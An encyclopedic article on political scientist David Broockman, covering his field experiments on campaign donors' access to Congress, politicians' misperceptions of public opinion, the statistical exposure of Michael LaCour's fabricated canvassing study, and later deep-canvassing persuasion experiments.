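# David Broockman: Political Scientist and Field-Experiment Researcher

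## Who is David Broockman, and how does he study politics?

David Broockman is an American political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He studies how voters choose, how politicians treat the people they represent, and whether campaigns and conversations can change anyone's mind. He usually runs field experiments, which are randomised experiments in real settings such as voters' doorsteps or legislators' offices. In 2015 he and two colleagues exposed Michael LaCour's study of doorstep canvassing as fabricated. He has since run persuasion experiments with the political scientist Joshua Kalla, and he worked on a trial in which the research group OpenResearch gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month.

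### Career

Broockman grew up in Austin, Texas, and planned to become an environmental engineer because he was worried about climate change. But he came to think that the technology to address it already existed and that what was missing was political will, as he told Pacific Standard for *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30* in 2014. So he studied political science at Yale, where he earned his BA in 2011. He had no plans for an academic career until he sat in on a course on designing experiments, later his own specialty, taught by the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber. He concluded from it that "we actually know almost nothing about how politics works" and that researchers could find out.

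In middle school, Broockman knocked on doors in Iowa for Howard Dean's presidential campaign. He later worked for his local member of Congress and served as a convention delegate for Barack Obama. He also ran field experiments outside universities, at the trade-union federation AFL-CIO, the Analyst Institute, Google and the liberal campaign group CREDO Action, according to the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality in *David Broockman*.

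Broockman earned his PhD at Berkeley in 2015. Eric Schickler chaired his dissertation committee for *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, and Jasjeet Sekhon was a member. That July, Broockman joined the Stanford Graduate School of Business as an assistant professor of political economy. Stanford promoted him to associate professor in 2019, and he returned to Berkeley in 2020.

David Broockman is an associate professor and director of the Berkeley Center for American Democracy, according to the Niskanen Center's *David Broockman*. The center works on polarization and threats to democracy, representation and accountability, and criminal justice and policing (Lempinen, *New Berkeley center seeks "to make American democracy better"*, 2024). In October 2025, it was advertising for staff to work under his guidance from July 2026 (Berkeley Center for American Democracy, 2025).

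His awards include a shared 2015 Leamer-Rosenthal Prize for open social science and the American Political Science Association's Emerging Scholar Award in public opinion and voting behavior. In 2024 he won an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *David Broockman* (2024), the fellowship funds his reassessment of to what extent politicians have grown more extreme and whether voters are more moderate than the politicians they elect.

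### Why randomise?

The debate over campaign money shows the problem that experiments are meant to solve. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), published in the American Journal of Political Science, reports that many people find it obvious that donations influence politicians, while most political scientists find it obvious that they don't.

Scholars couldn't tell from records alone whether donations win meetings with politicians. If donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, donors will get more meetings even if no politician ever grants one because of a donation. If donors instead give to doubtful legislators and ignore safe allies, donations can look useless even where they work. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured.

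Randomisation avoids this problem. The researcher randomly assigns people to a treatment group, which receives the thing being tested, or a control group, which doesn't and serves as the comparison. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in ideology, wealth, ambition and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

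Researchers can easily fool themselves, because someone who measures twenty outcomes can usually find one that changed purely by luck. To guard against this, they can file a pre-analysis plan, a public document that fixes which outcomes they will test, and how, before the results are known. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues posted two such plans for their analysis of 146 advertising experiments in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (2024). They also analysed one platform's complete archive of tests, including those with disappointing results.

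A null result, meaning a finding of no detectable effect, is more informative when the estimate is precise. An experiment on thirty people may find nothing even when there is a large effect. But if a large experiment finds an effect close to zero, with a margin of error of one percentage point either way, readers can rule out an effect much bigger than a point.

### Do donors get in the door?

Broockman's best early example of the method is an experiment on members of Congress. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) call it the first randomised field experiment on how contributions affect policymakers' behavior. They ran it in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, which then had around 3.5 million members. Broockman was a fellow at CREDO from 2011, according to the biography in Coursalytics' *David Broockman*.

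CREDO was looking for cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. The experiment covered all 191 House members of one party who had not yet signed on. In each district, the group first found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to come to a meeting.

Kalla and Broockman then sorted the offices into 64 blocks, normally of three, grouping legislators with similar environmental voting records, ideology, length of service and districts. Within each block chance picked one office for the treatment and left the others as controls. That made 64 treated offices and 127 controls. (There would have been 128, but an employee sent one office an email meant for another, and the team dropped it.)

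Every office's scheduler got the same email except for a few words. Control offices were told that "local constituents" wanted to discuss the bill, and treated offices that "local campaign donors" did. The email gave no names or sums and did not say that anyone had donated to the legislator in question. The attendees were all donors and the meetings took place, so the experiment involved no lie, although the offices did not know they were being studied. CREDO's staff answered follow-up questions from a script so that they would not handle donors' requests more carefully.

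The researchers measured the rank of the person each office offered for the meeting. They fixed the ranking before looking at any results, and two coders who did not know which email each office had received categorized the offices. However, the article does not mention a publicly filed pre-analysis plan.

| Most senior person offered | Control group (127 offices) | Treatment group (64 offices) | p-value |
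|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the wording had made no difference to any office. Kalla and Broockman calculated it by re-running the lottery on a computer under that assumption and counting how often such a gap appeared.

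So the word "donors" did little for the odds of getting a meeting. What changed was who turned up. (One sentence in the manuscript has this the wrong way round: it gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares of offices that scheduled a meeting, when those are the shares that did not.)

Only 3 of 127 control offices offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, against 8 of 64 treated offices. With counts this small, a few offices deciding differently would change the multiple a good deal, so "five times as likely" is an imprecise estimate. The two strong results remain significant after a strict correction for running five tests, and chance is a poor explanation for them. The result for members of Congress themselves falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold, and an overall test across all the ranks was right at that threshold.

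The design also cannot show why the offices responded, as Kalla and Broockman point out. They may have hoped to get money or to keep it from an opponent. They may have assumed that donors know or care more about policy, or taken the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO was serious about this bill. Kalla and Broockman reply that the consequence for political equality is the same whatever the motive, since groups without donors cannot send the more effective email. That seems right, but the motive still matters for choosing a remedy, because a rule that stops legislators from chasing money would not affect those who respond to donors because they think donors are well informed.

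The experiment also did not test whether access influences policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. The study did not test what donors get from the legislators they give to either, though Pacific Standard reported the result in those terms. Kalla and Broockman expect that a large cheque handed over in person would have at least as much effect as three words in an email, but this is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

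A later experiment found no evidence that donors had better access to officials. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested whether municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania complied more readily with freedom-of-information requests from political donors. This was not a replication, because an office has a legal duty to handle a records request, while a congressman's chief of staff can meet whomever he likes. The result still counts against any general claim that officials favor donors, and it suggests looking for the effect where officials have limited time and can choose how to spend it.

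### What legislators hear, and whom they answer

Race first drew Broockman into research. Before his last year at Yale, he spent a summer driving around the South, living out of a 1995 Honda, to find out whether Black officials represent Black people differently than white officials do. He watched politicians with their constituents and took notes. This was observation, though Pacific Standard calls it an experiment, and it could not separate the effect of a politician's race from other differences between districts.

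*Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests*, Broockman's 2013 field experiment, won the American Political Science Association's Lawrence Longley Award. He varied legislators' political incentive to help, since a politician who still helps when there are no votes to gain has some other motive. He concluded that Black politicians had more of that other motive where Black people's interests were concerned. Broockman could randomly assign the incentive but not the legislators' race, so the Black politicians may have differed from the others in ways besides race. Another of his early studies found that policymakers respond less to Black people. Broockman told Pacific Standard that lawyers, politicians and fundraisers had used his results to support efforts to elect minority candidates.

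Politicians may also misjudge the views of constituents they want to please. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked these politicians what share of their district held a given view, covering nine issues in total, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion from a large national survey.

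Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. Republicans accounted for much of the overall gap, even when Broockman and Skovron compared politicians from the same district. In districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed that opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one.

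Politicians still knew something about their districts. Those in more liberal districts perceived more liberal opinion, and the correlation was strong, but their estimates were off in a consistent direction.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes from who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. In earlier decades, when that imbalance was smaller, politicians did not seem to make the same mistake. This evidence is weaker than the donor study's because it comes from surveys, nobody randomised who contacted whom, and the explanation rests on two patterns that are only consistent with it. Broockman and Skovron acknowledged that the bias could shrink or reverse, for instance after the protests against Donald Trump's presidency.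 Their figures describe 2012 and 2014 and may not hold for politicians today.

### Why are members of Congress so extreme?

Broockman argued in his dissertation that scholars should compare voters and politicians one issue at a time, rather than reducing their views to a single ideology score. A voter who wants much higher taxes and a total ban on abortion would be classified as a moderate by such a score, though no moderate politician would satisfy her. He takes the same approach in his 2025 paper on Congress.

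Broockman and his co-authors surveyed voters in 27 congressional districts in four waves across the 2024 primaries and general election, with a total sample of 31,254. They first released the resulting paper as *Tracing Polarization's Roots* and later revised it as *Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice*. In a Bluesky thread, Broockman (2025) described the voters usually blamed for polarization, who are supposedly either primary voters who follow politics closely and like extremists or general-election voters who are too ignorant or too loyal to their party to prefer a moderate.

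The survey's results fit neither story well. By election day, general-election voters could correctly identify 40% of the candidate positions they were asked about, compared with 22% for primary voters. Yet when voters in either group learned that a candidate agreed with them on an issue, they became about 14 percentage points more likely to vote for that candidate. In general elections, this held even when the candidate belonged to the other party.

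Broockman and his co-authors point to the party label as the explanation. In a November election, a voter who knows nothing else about two candidates can still guess most of their positions from their parties, but in a primary all the candidates have the same label. Two findings support this explanation. Voters learned as much about obscure candidates as about famous ones, and they were three times as likely to learn a stereotypical position, such as a Democrat's support for healthcare, as an unusual one. Primary voters may well want candidates who agree with them but fail to identify them.

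Nominating a moderate in a close district helps a party, but most voters will assume that she holds the party's typical views. Broockman argues that a party needs a moderate reputation nationwide to win some seats, but that interest groups and others might not want to build one by, for instance, having moderates in safe seats.

Nobody randomised what voters learned, so the results could reflect projection. People who already like a candidate may assume that the candidate agrees with them, and their vote would then explain the belief, not the reverse. Broockman acknowledged this problem and said that the paper gives reasons to think it does not account for the results. In May 2025 he wrote that interest-group endorsements had "major influence", worth about 15 points among voters who learned of them, but in the revised abstract he and his co-authors write only that endorsements "may also affect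 choices". They kept the 14-point estimate for issues.

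## How did Broockman and his colleagues expose the LaCour study?

In December 2014, the journal Science published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at UCLA, and Donald Green, who had taught Broockman at Yale and was by then at Columbia. They reported that a single doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser increased voters' support for same-sex marriage for at least nine months. In May 2015, Broockman, Joshua Kalla and the Yale political scientist Peter Aronow published evidence that the survey data behind this result were not what LaCour claimed.

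### What the study claimed

LaCour and Green described an experiment with 972 voters and 41 canvassers, 22 of them gay. The voters lived in parts of Southern California that had backed a ban on same-sex marriage in 2008, and they had already joined a seemingly unrelated online survey. Canvassers recruited by the Los Angeles LGBT Center knocked on their doors. Voters were randomly assigned to a conversation about either same-sex marriage or recycling. Those who heard about recycling served as a placebo group. Canvassers contacted them in the same way but discussed an unrelated subject, so the visit itself could not explain a difference in opinion between the groups.

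The marriage conversations lasted 22 minutes on average. Gay canvassers told voters that they wanted to marry but the law did not let them, while straight canvassers told the same story about a child, friend or relative. Both groups seemed to move opinion by about half a point on a five-point scale within days. The straight canvassers' effect mostly faded within a month. But after nine months, voters who had discussed marriage with a gay canvasser were 0.77 points more supportive than those who had discussed recycling with one, roughly the difference in support between Georgia and Massachusetts. Even the housemates of voters who had discussed marriage with a gay canvasser had supposedly moved by 0.41 points.

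Political scientists knew that opinions are hard to shift and tend to drift back. *Fake Science, Real Consequences* (Healy, 2015) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman saying "wow" in response to the size of the effects. Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist at Stanford, found the result implausible when a radio producer described it to him, but stopped doubting it when he saw Green's name on the paper. National newspapers and the radio programme This American Life covered the study, according to an NPR report carried by WGBH. The Yes side in Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage said the study had "provided a template".

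### Early doubts

Broockman first saw the results in September 2013, when LaCour showed them to him on an iPad over breakfast at a conference in Chicago. He wanted to run his own version, but estimated that about 10,000 respondents at about $100 each would cost $1 million, which no ordinary graduate student could pay. That December he called uSamp, the survey firm LaCour said he had used, without mentioning LaCour's name. The salesperson was unsure the firm could do such work, and most of the dozens of other firms Broockman wrote to could not. He assumed that LaCour had some trick and would eventually reveal it.

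Late in 2014 Broockman obtained the study's data and found them too orderly. He told about a dozen friends and advisers, and most advised him to leave it alone, either because there was probably an innocent explanation or because challenging the work could hurt him even if there wasn't. Neil Malhotra, a professor at the Stanford business school, which had just offered Broockman a job, told him not to go public even with proof because there was little reward for it. Malhotra suggested handing the matter to someone already known for debunking. Broockman got some feedback from one such researcher, Uri Simonsohn, but it was inconclusive.

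On 20 December 2014, Broockman posted his analysis anonymously on a message board for political scientists, hoping that someone with less to lose would pursue it. The moderator deleted the post. Broockman also tested whether the changes in people's answers followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, and found that they didn't. He had forgotten that answers on a scale from 0 to 100 can't go past either end, which distorts the curve. He thinks colleagues would have caught the mistake if he had felt able to talk openly.

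This part of the story is based on what Broockman told a journalist after the exposure. The log of events that he, Kalla and Aronow published does not begin until January 2015.

### May 2015

Press accounts differ over the order of events, but *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, by Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), gives a date for each step. According to their log, they built the case in less than two weeks.

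On 6 May Broockman and Kalla launched a pilot for their own canvassing study, on prejudice against transgender people in Miami. They wrote to 13,878 voters, offering as much money per survey as LaCour had reported paying. After a week about 100 had agreed to take part, a response rate of less than 1%, while LaCour and Green had reported over 12%. Broockman and Kalla could not reproduce the response rate, and their pilot had not yet reached the stage of testing whether canvassing works. WGBH's report that other researchers tried and failed to replicate the data gives the impression that they had tested this.

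On 15 May they called the survey firm to ask how it had managed this, and asked for Jason Peterson, the employee whose emails LaCour had forwarded to his partners. Staff told them that the firm had never employed anyone of that name, did not know of the project and could not have done much of the work LaCour described. The two went back to the data the same day and found four of the eight irregularities they later published. They told Green, who suggested further checks, and one of these revealed another irregularity.

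Aronow joined on 16 May to make sure that they were carrying out one of Green's suggestions correctly. He was a specialist in the relevant statistics and had co-written a working paper that used LaCour's data. That day Broockman thought that LaCour's first round of answers, which looked like real survey data, might have come from an existing survey, the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP). The survey was not generally available, but Kalla found a copy among the files another researcher had posted with an unrelated article, and it matched LaCour's first round.

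Broockman and his colleagues sent Green a full report on 17 May. They went to him first so that LaCour would have less chance to contrive an explanation. Green agreed to seek a retraction unless LaCour could account for the findings. On 19 May, Green sent his request to Science and the trio posted their report. Broockman graduated that day, and he and Kalla kept slipping out of the ceremonies to work on the report.

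### What was wrong with the numbers?

The data supposedly came from 11,948 voters whom LaCour had surveyed repeatedly. One of the main questions was a feeling thermometer, a rating from 0 to 100 of how warmly someone feels toward a group, in this case gay men and lesbians.

Broockman and his colleagues considered the match with CCAP their most compelling evidence. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of people in each dataset who gave a particular answer or a lower one, and measures the largest gap between the two shares across the scale. A high p-value means the test detected no difference between the two sets of answers.

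| Survey compared with LaCour's first-round answers | Largest gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CCAP, whole country, 2012 | 0.9 points | 0.48 |
| CCAP, California only, 2012 | 6.0 points | below 0.001 |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | 21.1 points | below 0.001 |
| Miami, 2015 | 24.5 points | below 0.001 |
| American National Election Study, 2000 | 24.7 points | below 0.001 |
| American National Election Study, 2002 | 27.8 points | below 0.001 |
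| American National Election Study, 2004 | 25.5 points | below 0.001 |

The lack of a detectable difference from the national survey is informative, because the same test easily detected a gap of six points. It is also strange that people recruited in Los Angeles County, partly by referral from friends and family, matched the nation almost perfectly but matched other Californians less well. LaCour's second experiment, with new people from a different part of the county, also matched his first (largest gap 1.4 points, p = 0.85).

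In the later rounds, the problem was that answers changed too little and too regularly. Feeling thermometers are unreliable, and someone who answers 70 today may well answer 60 next month without having changed their mind. Yet in the second experiment's control group, which no canvasser visited, first-round answers correlated with those in each later round at about 0.96 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The changes that did occur followed a bell curve, and none of the 3,160 later answers departed markedly from it, although in a real survey of that size some people would misread the scale or click in the wrong place.

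This is what one would expect if someone had taken the first-round answers and added fresh random noise for each later round. Rounds two and three would then resemble each other only because both resemble round one, and their correlation should be about the product of their correlations with round one. Those correlations were 0.972 for round two and 0.959 for round three, which multiply to 0.932. The correlation between rounds two and three was 0.931. Real people who change their minds between the first and second rounds often stay changed in the third, which would raise that correlation.

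People also tend to give round numbers. In the first round, 231 of the 1,203 people in this control group answered exactly 50, but in the next only 34 of 1,039 did. The number who answered exactly 0 rose from one to 38. Adding random noise to the first-round answers would produce both changes. It would move answers off 50 and push some low ones below zero, and whoever made the data would have to reset those to 0.

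Broockman and colleagues then tried the method themselves by taking the CCAP answers, adding noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, rounding, and cutting off anything outside the scale. The result was not statistically distinguishable from LaCour's third round (p = 0.22).

They wrote that none of the irregularities was definitive alone, and most have a possible innocent explanation. The near-perfect correlation of 0.998 in the first experiment could have arisen because the second survey showed people their earlier answer as the starting point, which an early draft of the paper mentioned. A new question format might explain why the 50s vanished, but then people who moved off 50 should have leaned consistently to one side, and their later answers were essentially uncorrelated. LaCour might have posted the wrong file, perhaps simulated data for a course, so the team first checked whether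 the file reproduced a published estimate, and it did exactly.

The eight oddities are not all independent evidence, because several result from the same added noise. The case is strong because one simple procedure explains all of them, whereas the innocent explanations each cover only one. The team also listed what they could not check. Their copy of CCAP lacked the question on same-sex marriage, and the posted file did not identify canvassers, which made it hard to examine the treatment group's answers.

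The canvassing was real, and the Los Angeles canvassers divided voters into groups as the design required, but LaCour never surveyed the participants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In the Drive to Prove Results, a Los Angeles Charity Gets Snagged*.

### The retraction and LaCour's reply

In his letter to Science, quoted by WGBH, Green described non-statistical evidence against the study. Lynn Vavreck, LaCour's adviser, had confronted him on 18 May, and nobody could trace his data to a source file at Qualtrics, the online survey platform he said he had used. LaCour said he had accidentally deleted the file, but a Qualtrics representative examined the account and found no evidence of a deletion. The next day Vavreck asked for respondents' contact details so that someone could verify that they had taken part, and LaCour refused.

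Science published an expression of concern on 20 May and retracted the paper on 28 May. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015), the journal's editor-in-chief, gave two reasons: LaCour had misrepresented the payments to respondents and had named funders who did not fund the study. LaCour's attorney had confirmed both. She added that independent researchers had noted statistical irregularities and that LaCour had not produced the original data, but she did not write that he had fabricated them. Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections* (2015) called him the co-author who "admitted to faking the data", but Green had told Broockman and his colleagues only that LaCour had confessed to falsely describing at least some details of how he collected the data.

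LaCour replied on 29 May with a 23-page document. He apologised for misrepresenting the incentives and funding, and said he had raffled Apple products to respondents instead of paying them. The Ford Foundation grant he had listed did not exist. According to the Daily Bruin's *Graduate student responds to allegations of falsifying data in study* (2015), he told The New York Times that he had lied about funders because some colleagues doubted the study and he wanted to make it more credible.

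LaCour conceded much less about the data. iMediaEthics quoted his main objection, that Broockman and colleagues had picked the wrong CCAP variable and then manipulated it to resemble his data, and that the correct variable did not match. The "manipulation" was presumably their decision to count non-answers as 50, which they had disclosed and justified as the usual convention. Even if LaCour was right about the variable, the objection does not help him much, because answers from Los Angeles voters have no more reason to match the wrong variable in a national survey than the right one, and the choice of variable does not explain the strange later rounds.

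LaCour also wrote that he had destroyed the raw data because university rules required it, which is hard to reconcile with the accidental deletion described in Green's letter. He argued that Broockman and Kalla had a low response rate because they had not followed his sampling method. That might be true, but it would not explain why the survey firm had never heard of him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The latest on the LaCour paper on same-sex marriage advocacy* quoted the journalist Jesse Singal, who pointed out that LaCour never mentioned uSamp in his reply. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow answered in a short joint statement that they stood by their findings and that LaCour had not meaningfully addressed them.

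LaCour's more serious complaint was that his critics had investigated him without his knowledge, had not shown him their critique and had skipped peer review. Ordinarily a researcher should get the chance to explain an anomaly before it becomes public. Green and Vavreck gave him some chance to produce evidence that only he could have had, such as the source file or the respondents' names, and he produced neither. LaCour said, however, that Vavreck did not tell him who his accusers were or exactly what they alleged.

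Princeton withdrew the assistant professorship it had offered LaCour, and the Carnegie Corporation withdrew a fellowship from Green. Green called his failure to verify the original data "a serious mistake".

### Open data and the cost of speaking up

Broockman, Kalla and Aronow shared a 2015 Leamer-Rosenthal Prize for exposing the study, in the category for emerging researchers. BITSS, the Berkeley group that awards the prize, noted in *Winners of Inaugural Social Science Transparency Prizes Announced* (2015) that going public can be risky for young researchers. Each winning individual or group received $10,000.

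Broockman gives most of the credit to LaCour's posted data. "The hero here is open data," he said in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). The team could not have run any tests without the posted file, and they found CCAP only because someone else had also shared data. But their first hard evidence came from a phone call, and a more careful forger could have posted a file with messier noise.

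In the same interview, Broockman said that open data, pre-analysis plans and adequate sample sizes had been fringe ideas in 2015 and were now nearly universal in psychology, political science and economics. Kalla was less sure. He still saw resistance, especially to pre-analysis plans and demands for large enough samples, because researchers need to publish to keep their jobs.

Broockman and Kalla both think that critics still face risks. Just after the exposure, Broockman said his peers had all reacted positively, but ten years later he recalled people asking whether he and Kalla had followed the right procedure, when no established procedure existed. He told Retraction Watch that many people's first instinct is still to criticise whoever raises the problem. Kalla advises graduate students to approach authors directly and respectfully, partly because evidence as clear as theirs is rare.

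They also think fraud gets too much attention. Broockman compared cases like LaCour's to plane crashes and said fraud was not among his top five reasons why published research is less truthful than it could be. He worries more about researchers who try many analyses and report the ones that worked, or who drop inconvenient data. Kalla worries most about sloppiness, and he and Broockman check each other's code.

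## What did Broockman and Kalla find when they tested persuasion themselves?

After exposing LaCour's study, Broockman and Kalla finished the canvassing experiment they had been preparing, then ran many more. Their main finding is that a conversation can slightly change how people feel about an unpopular group, with effects that last for months, whereas campaign visits and ads just before a general election persuade almost nobody.

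### Making the experiment affordable

Experiments on canvassing are very expensive because most people on the canvassers' lists are out or don't open the door. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) worked out how much these experiments cost and how to reduce that cost.

Suppose a conversation moves opinion by five percentage points among the people who have it, and 20% of people answer the door. In a standard design, canvassers visit only the treatment group, and researchers later survey everyone in both groups. They can't compare only the people who answered, because they don't know who in the control group would have answered. The five-point effect therefore shrinks to one point when averaged across the whole treatment group. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes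 25 times the sample. Broockman and colleagues calculate that researchers would need about 80,000 survey responses for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 3,200 if canvassers could reach everyone.

In a placebo design, canvassers visit both groups and say the same things until the right person has come to the door. Researchers then compare only the people who came to the door, among whom the effect is still five points. They need 3,200 of these people, so they have to start with 3,200/0.2, or 16,000, which is a fifth of 80,000.

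The general formulas give the same answer. If N is the number of people assigned, A is the share who answer the door, and σ² is the variance of the survey answers, the variance of the estimated effect is about 4σ²/(NA²) in the standard design and 4σ²/(NA) in the placebo design. The standard design therefore needs 1/A times as many people for the same precision, or five times as many when A is 0.2.

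Most of the saving comes from surveys, because researchers need to survey only the 3,200 people who answered the door. The number of doors to visit falls less sharply, from 40,000 to 16,000, because canvassers must also visit the placebo group. At the paper's example prices of $3 a knock and $5 a survey, the total cost would fall from $520,000 to $64,000 if everyone answered the survey.

These formulas assume that researchers put half the people in each group, that the conversation affects everyone equally, that nobody in the control group hears the message and that one person's assignment doesn't change another person's answers. The placebo design also requires that the same kinds of people answer the door in both groups, that the same kinds later drop out of the surveys, and that the placebo conversation has no effect on the opinion being studied.

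Broockman and his colleagues combined the placebo with three other practices. They surveyed people online, ran the first survey before any canvasser visited, and combined several questions on the same subject into an index. They recruited people for the first survey by mail, because about 75% of people who have answered one survey answer the next, compared with about 7% of voters contacted for the first time. In one study, using an index raised the correlation between people's earlier and later answers from about 0.5 to 0.9, which makes an effect much easier to detect. With all four practices, an experiment that would otherwise cost over $1 million could cost about $20,000.

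The method's weakness is that it measures effects only on people who join a survey, open the door and answer again later. Online recruits were somewhat more educated and politically active than other voters. But they resembled the full voter list more closely than telephone respondents did, judging by the available records.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep in Miami

In April 2016, Science published the experiment that Broockman and Kalla had begun in Miami. It tested whether long, non-judgmental doorstep conversations, in which canvasser and voter exchange personal stories, could reduce prejudice against transgender people, whom a new county law protected from discrimination. The method is now called deep canvassing.

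In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on repealing the law, asked what they thought, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. The canvassers then asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect that experience to what transgender people go through. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voters' minds.

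Broockman and Kalla wrote to 68,378 voters. Of these, 1,825 completed the first survey, and 501 of those later came to the door when canvassers visited. Fifteen of the 56 canvassers were transgender. Four follow-up surveys ran from three days to three months after the visit, and 385 people answered the last one.

Voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on a feeling thermometer than the placebo group did. For comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters' attitudes were still more favorable three months later. The conversations worked with both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

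The evidence on the law itself is weaker. In the first two follow-ups, the groups did not differ in their support for it. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the six-week survey on. The groups then differed by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. They had registered this reasoning before that survey. They also showed everyone an attack ad against such laws. Support dropped in both groups, but the gap remained. However, the gap after the ad and the gap at three months are statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

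Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reported that the new paper suggested the retracted one had been correct. That is fair of the general idea that one short conversation can have a lasting effect. But LaCour and Green had claimed that the effect lasted only when the canvasser was gay, and in Miami it didn't matter who the canvasser was.

### Stories or arguments?

The Miami conversation had many parts, any of which might have produced its effect. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) examined those parts in three further experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places.

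Broockman and Kalla ran the most informative of the three experiments in Tennessee and California in 2018, on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants. One group got the full conversation, in which canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. A second group heard the same arguments and corrections of misconceptions, but without the stories. A placebo group had a one-minute conversation about something else.

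A second experiment, about transgender people, compared the full conversation with a version in which canvassers neither told personal stories nor asked for them. Instead, they showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman telling her story. In the third experiment, canvassers had the conversation by telephone.

| Experiment | What canvassers used | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
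| Miami, transgender people | Personal stories, video, arguments | 0.16 |
| Tennessee and California, immigrants | Personal stories, arguments | 0.08 |
| Tennessee and California, immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02 (could be zero) |
| Four cities, transgender people | Personal stories, video, arguments | 0.08 |
| Four cities, transgender people | Video, arguments | 0.08 |
| Same four areas, by telephone | Personal stories, arguments | 0.04 |

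The effects are averages over all the questions and follow-up surveys. They include everyone who came to the door or the phone, even those who then declined to talk. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.08 standard deviations is about four percentage points.

So arguments alone achieved little, and adding stories made a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on immigration attitudes was still present about four and a half months later, after a midterm campaign in which Trump repeatedly attacked immigrants. But the full conversation averaged 11 minutes, compared with five for arguments alone, and the extra time could have contributed to the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that adding filler to the shorter conversation would have introduced another difference. They also note that the longer version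 did no better than the shorter one in the second experiment, though they could not rule out a meaningful difference between those two versions.

The effects are small, at most about half the size of Miami's. Kalla and Broockman had predicted something like this when they registered the second and third experiments, because the local groups were new to the technique while the Miami team had practised it for years. That explanation is reasonable, but it is bad news for anyone hoping to use deep canvassing on a large scale, since most canvassers would be new to it.

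Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need very many conversations to move public opinion noticeably. In their immigration results, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, or one extra case of strong support for every 25 people reached. At 11 minutes per conversation, reaching 25 people takes about four and a half hours, not counting walking between houses and knocking on doors that nobody answers.

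All of these results also come from surveys, and people might give the answers they think the researchers want. To guard against this, Kalla and Broockman presented the surveys as unrelated to the canvassing and buried the relevant questions among dozens of others. They also looked for signs of suspicion and found none. The best evidence that people weren't just being polite comes from an earlier canvass on abortion in Los Angeles, which Broockman and colleagues report. Volunteers there also spent about ten minutes asking people for personal stories, and the surveys used the same design, but the canvass had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. If politeness produced the other results, it should have produced one here too. The abortion study also shows that telling stories doesn't always work. None of these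 experiments measured whether deep canvassing changes how people vote or treat others.

### Does listening help?

In the immigration experiment, canvassers who exchanged stories also listened without judging. Kalla and Broockman had argued that such listening mattered because people who don't feel attacked have less need to defend their views. But because these canvassers did both, the experiment could not show which worked.

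Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, separated the effects of storytelling and listening. Trained canvassers spoke with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether they would practise high-quality listening. This let them compare the story with and without listening.

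The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and both effects were still present five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, as the theory predicted. But it did not make them more likely to change their minds, and the story worked just as well without it. *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), a news item from the British Friends of the Hebrew University, quotes Roni Porat, a co-author, as saying of listening that "its role in changing minds may be more limited than previously thought".

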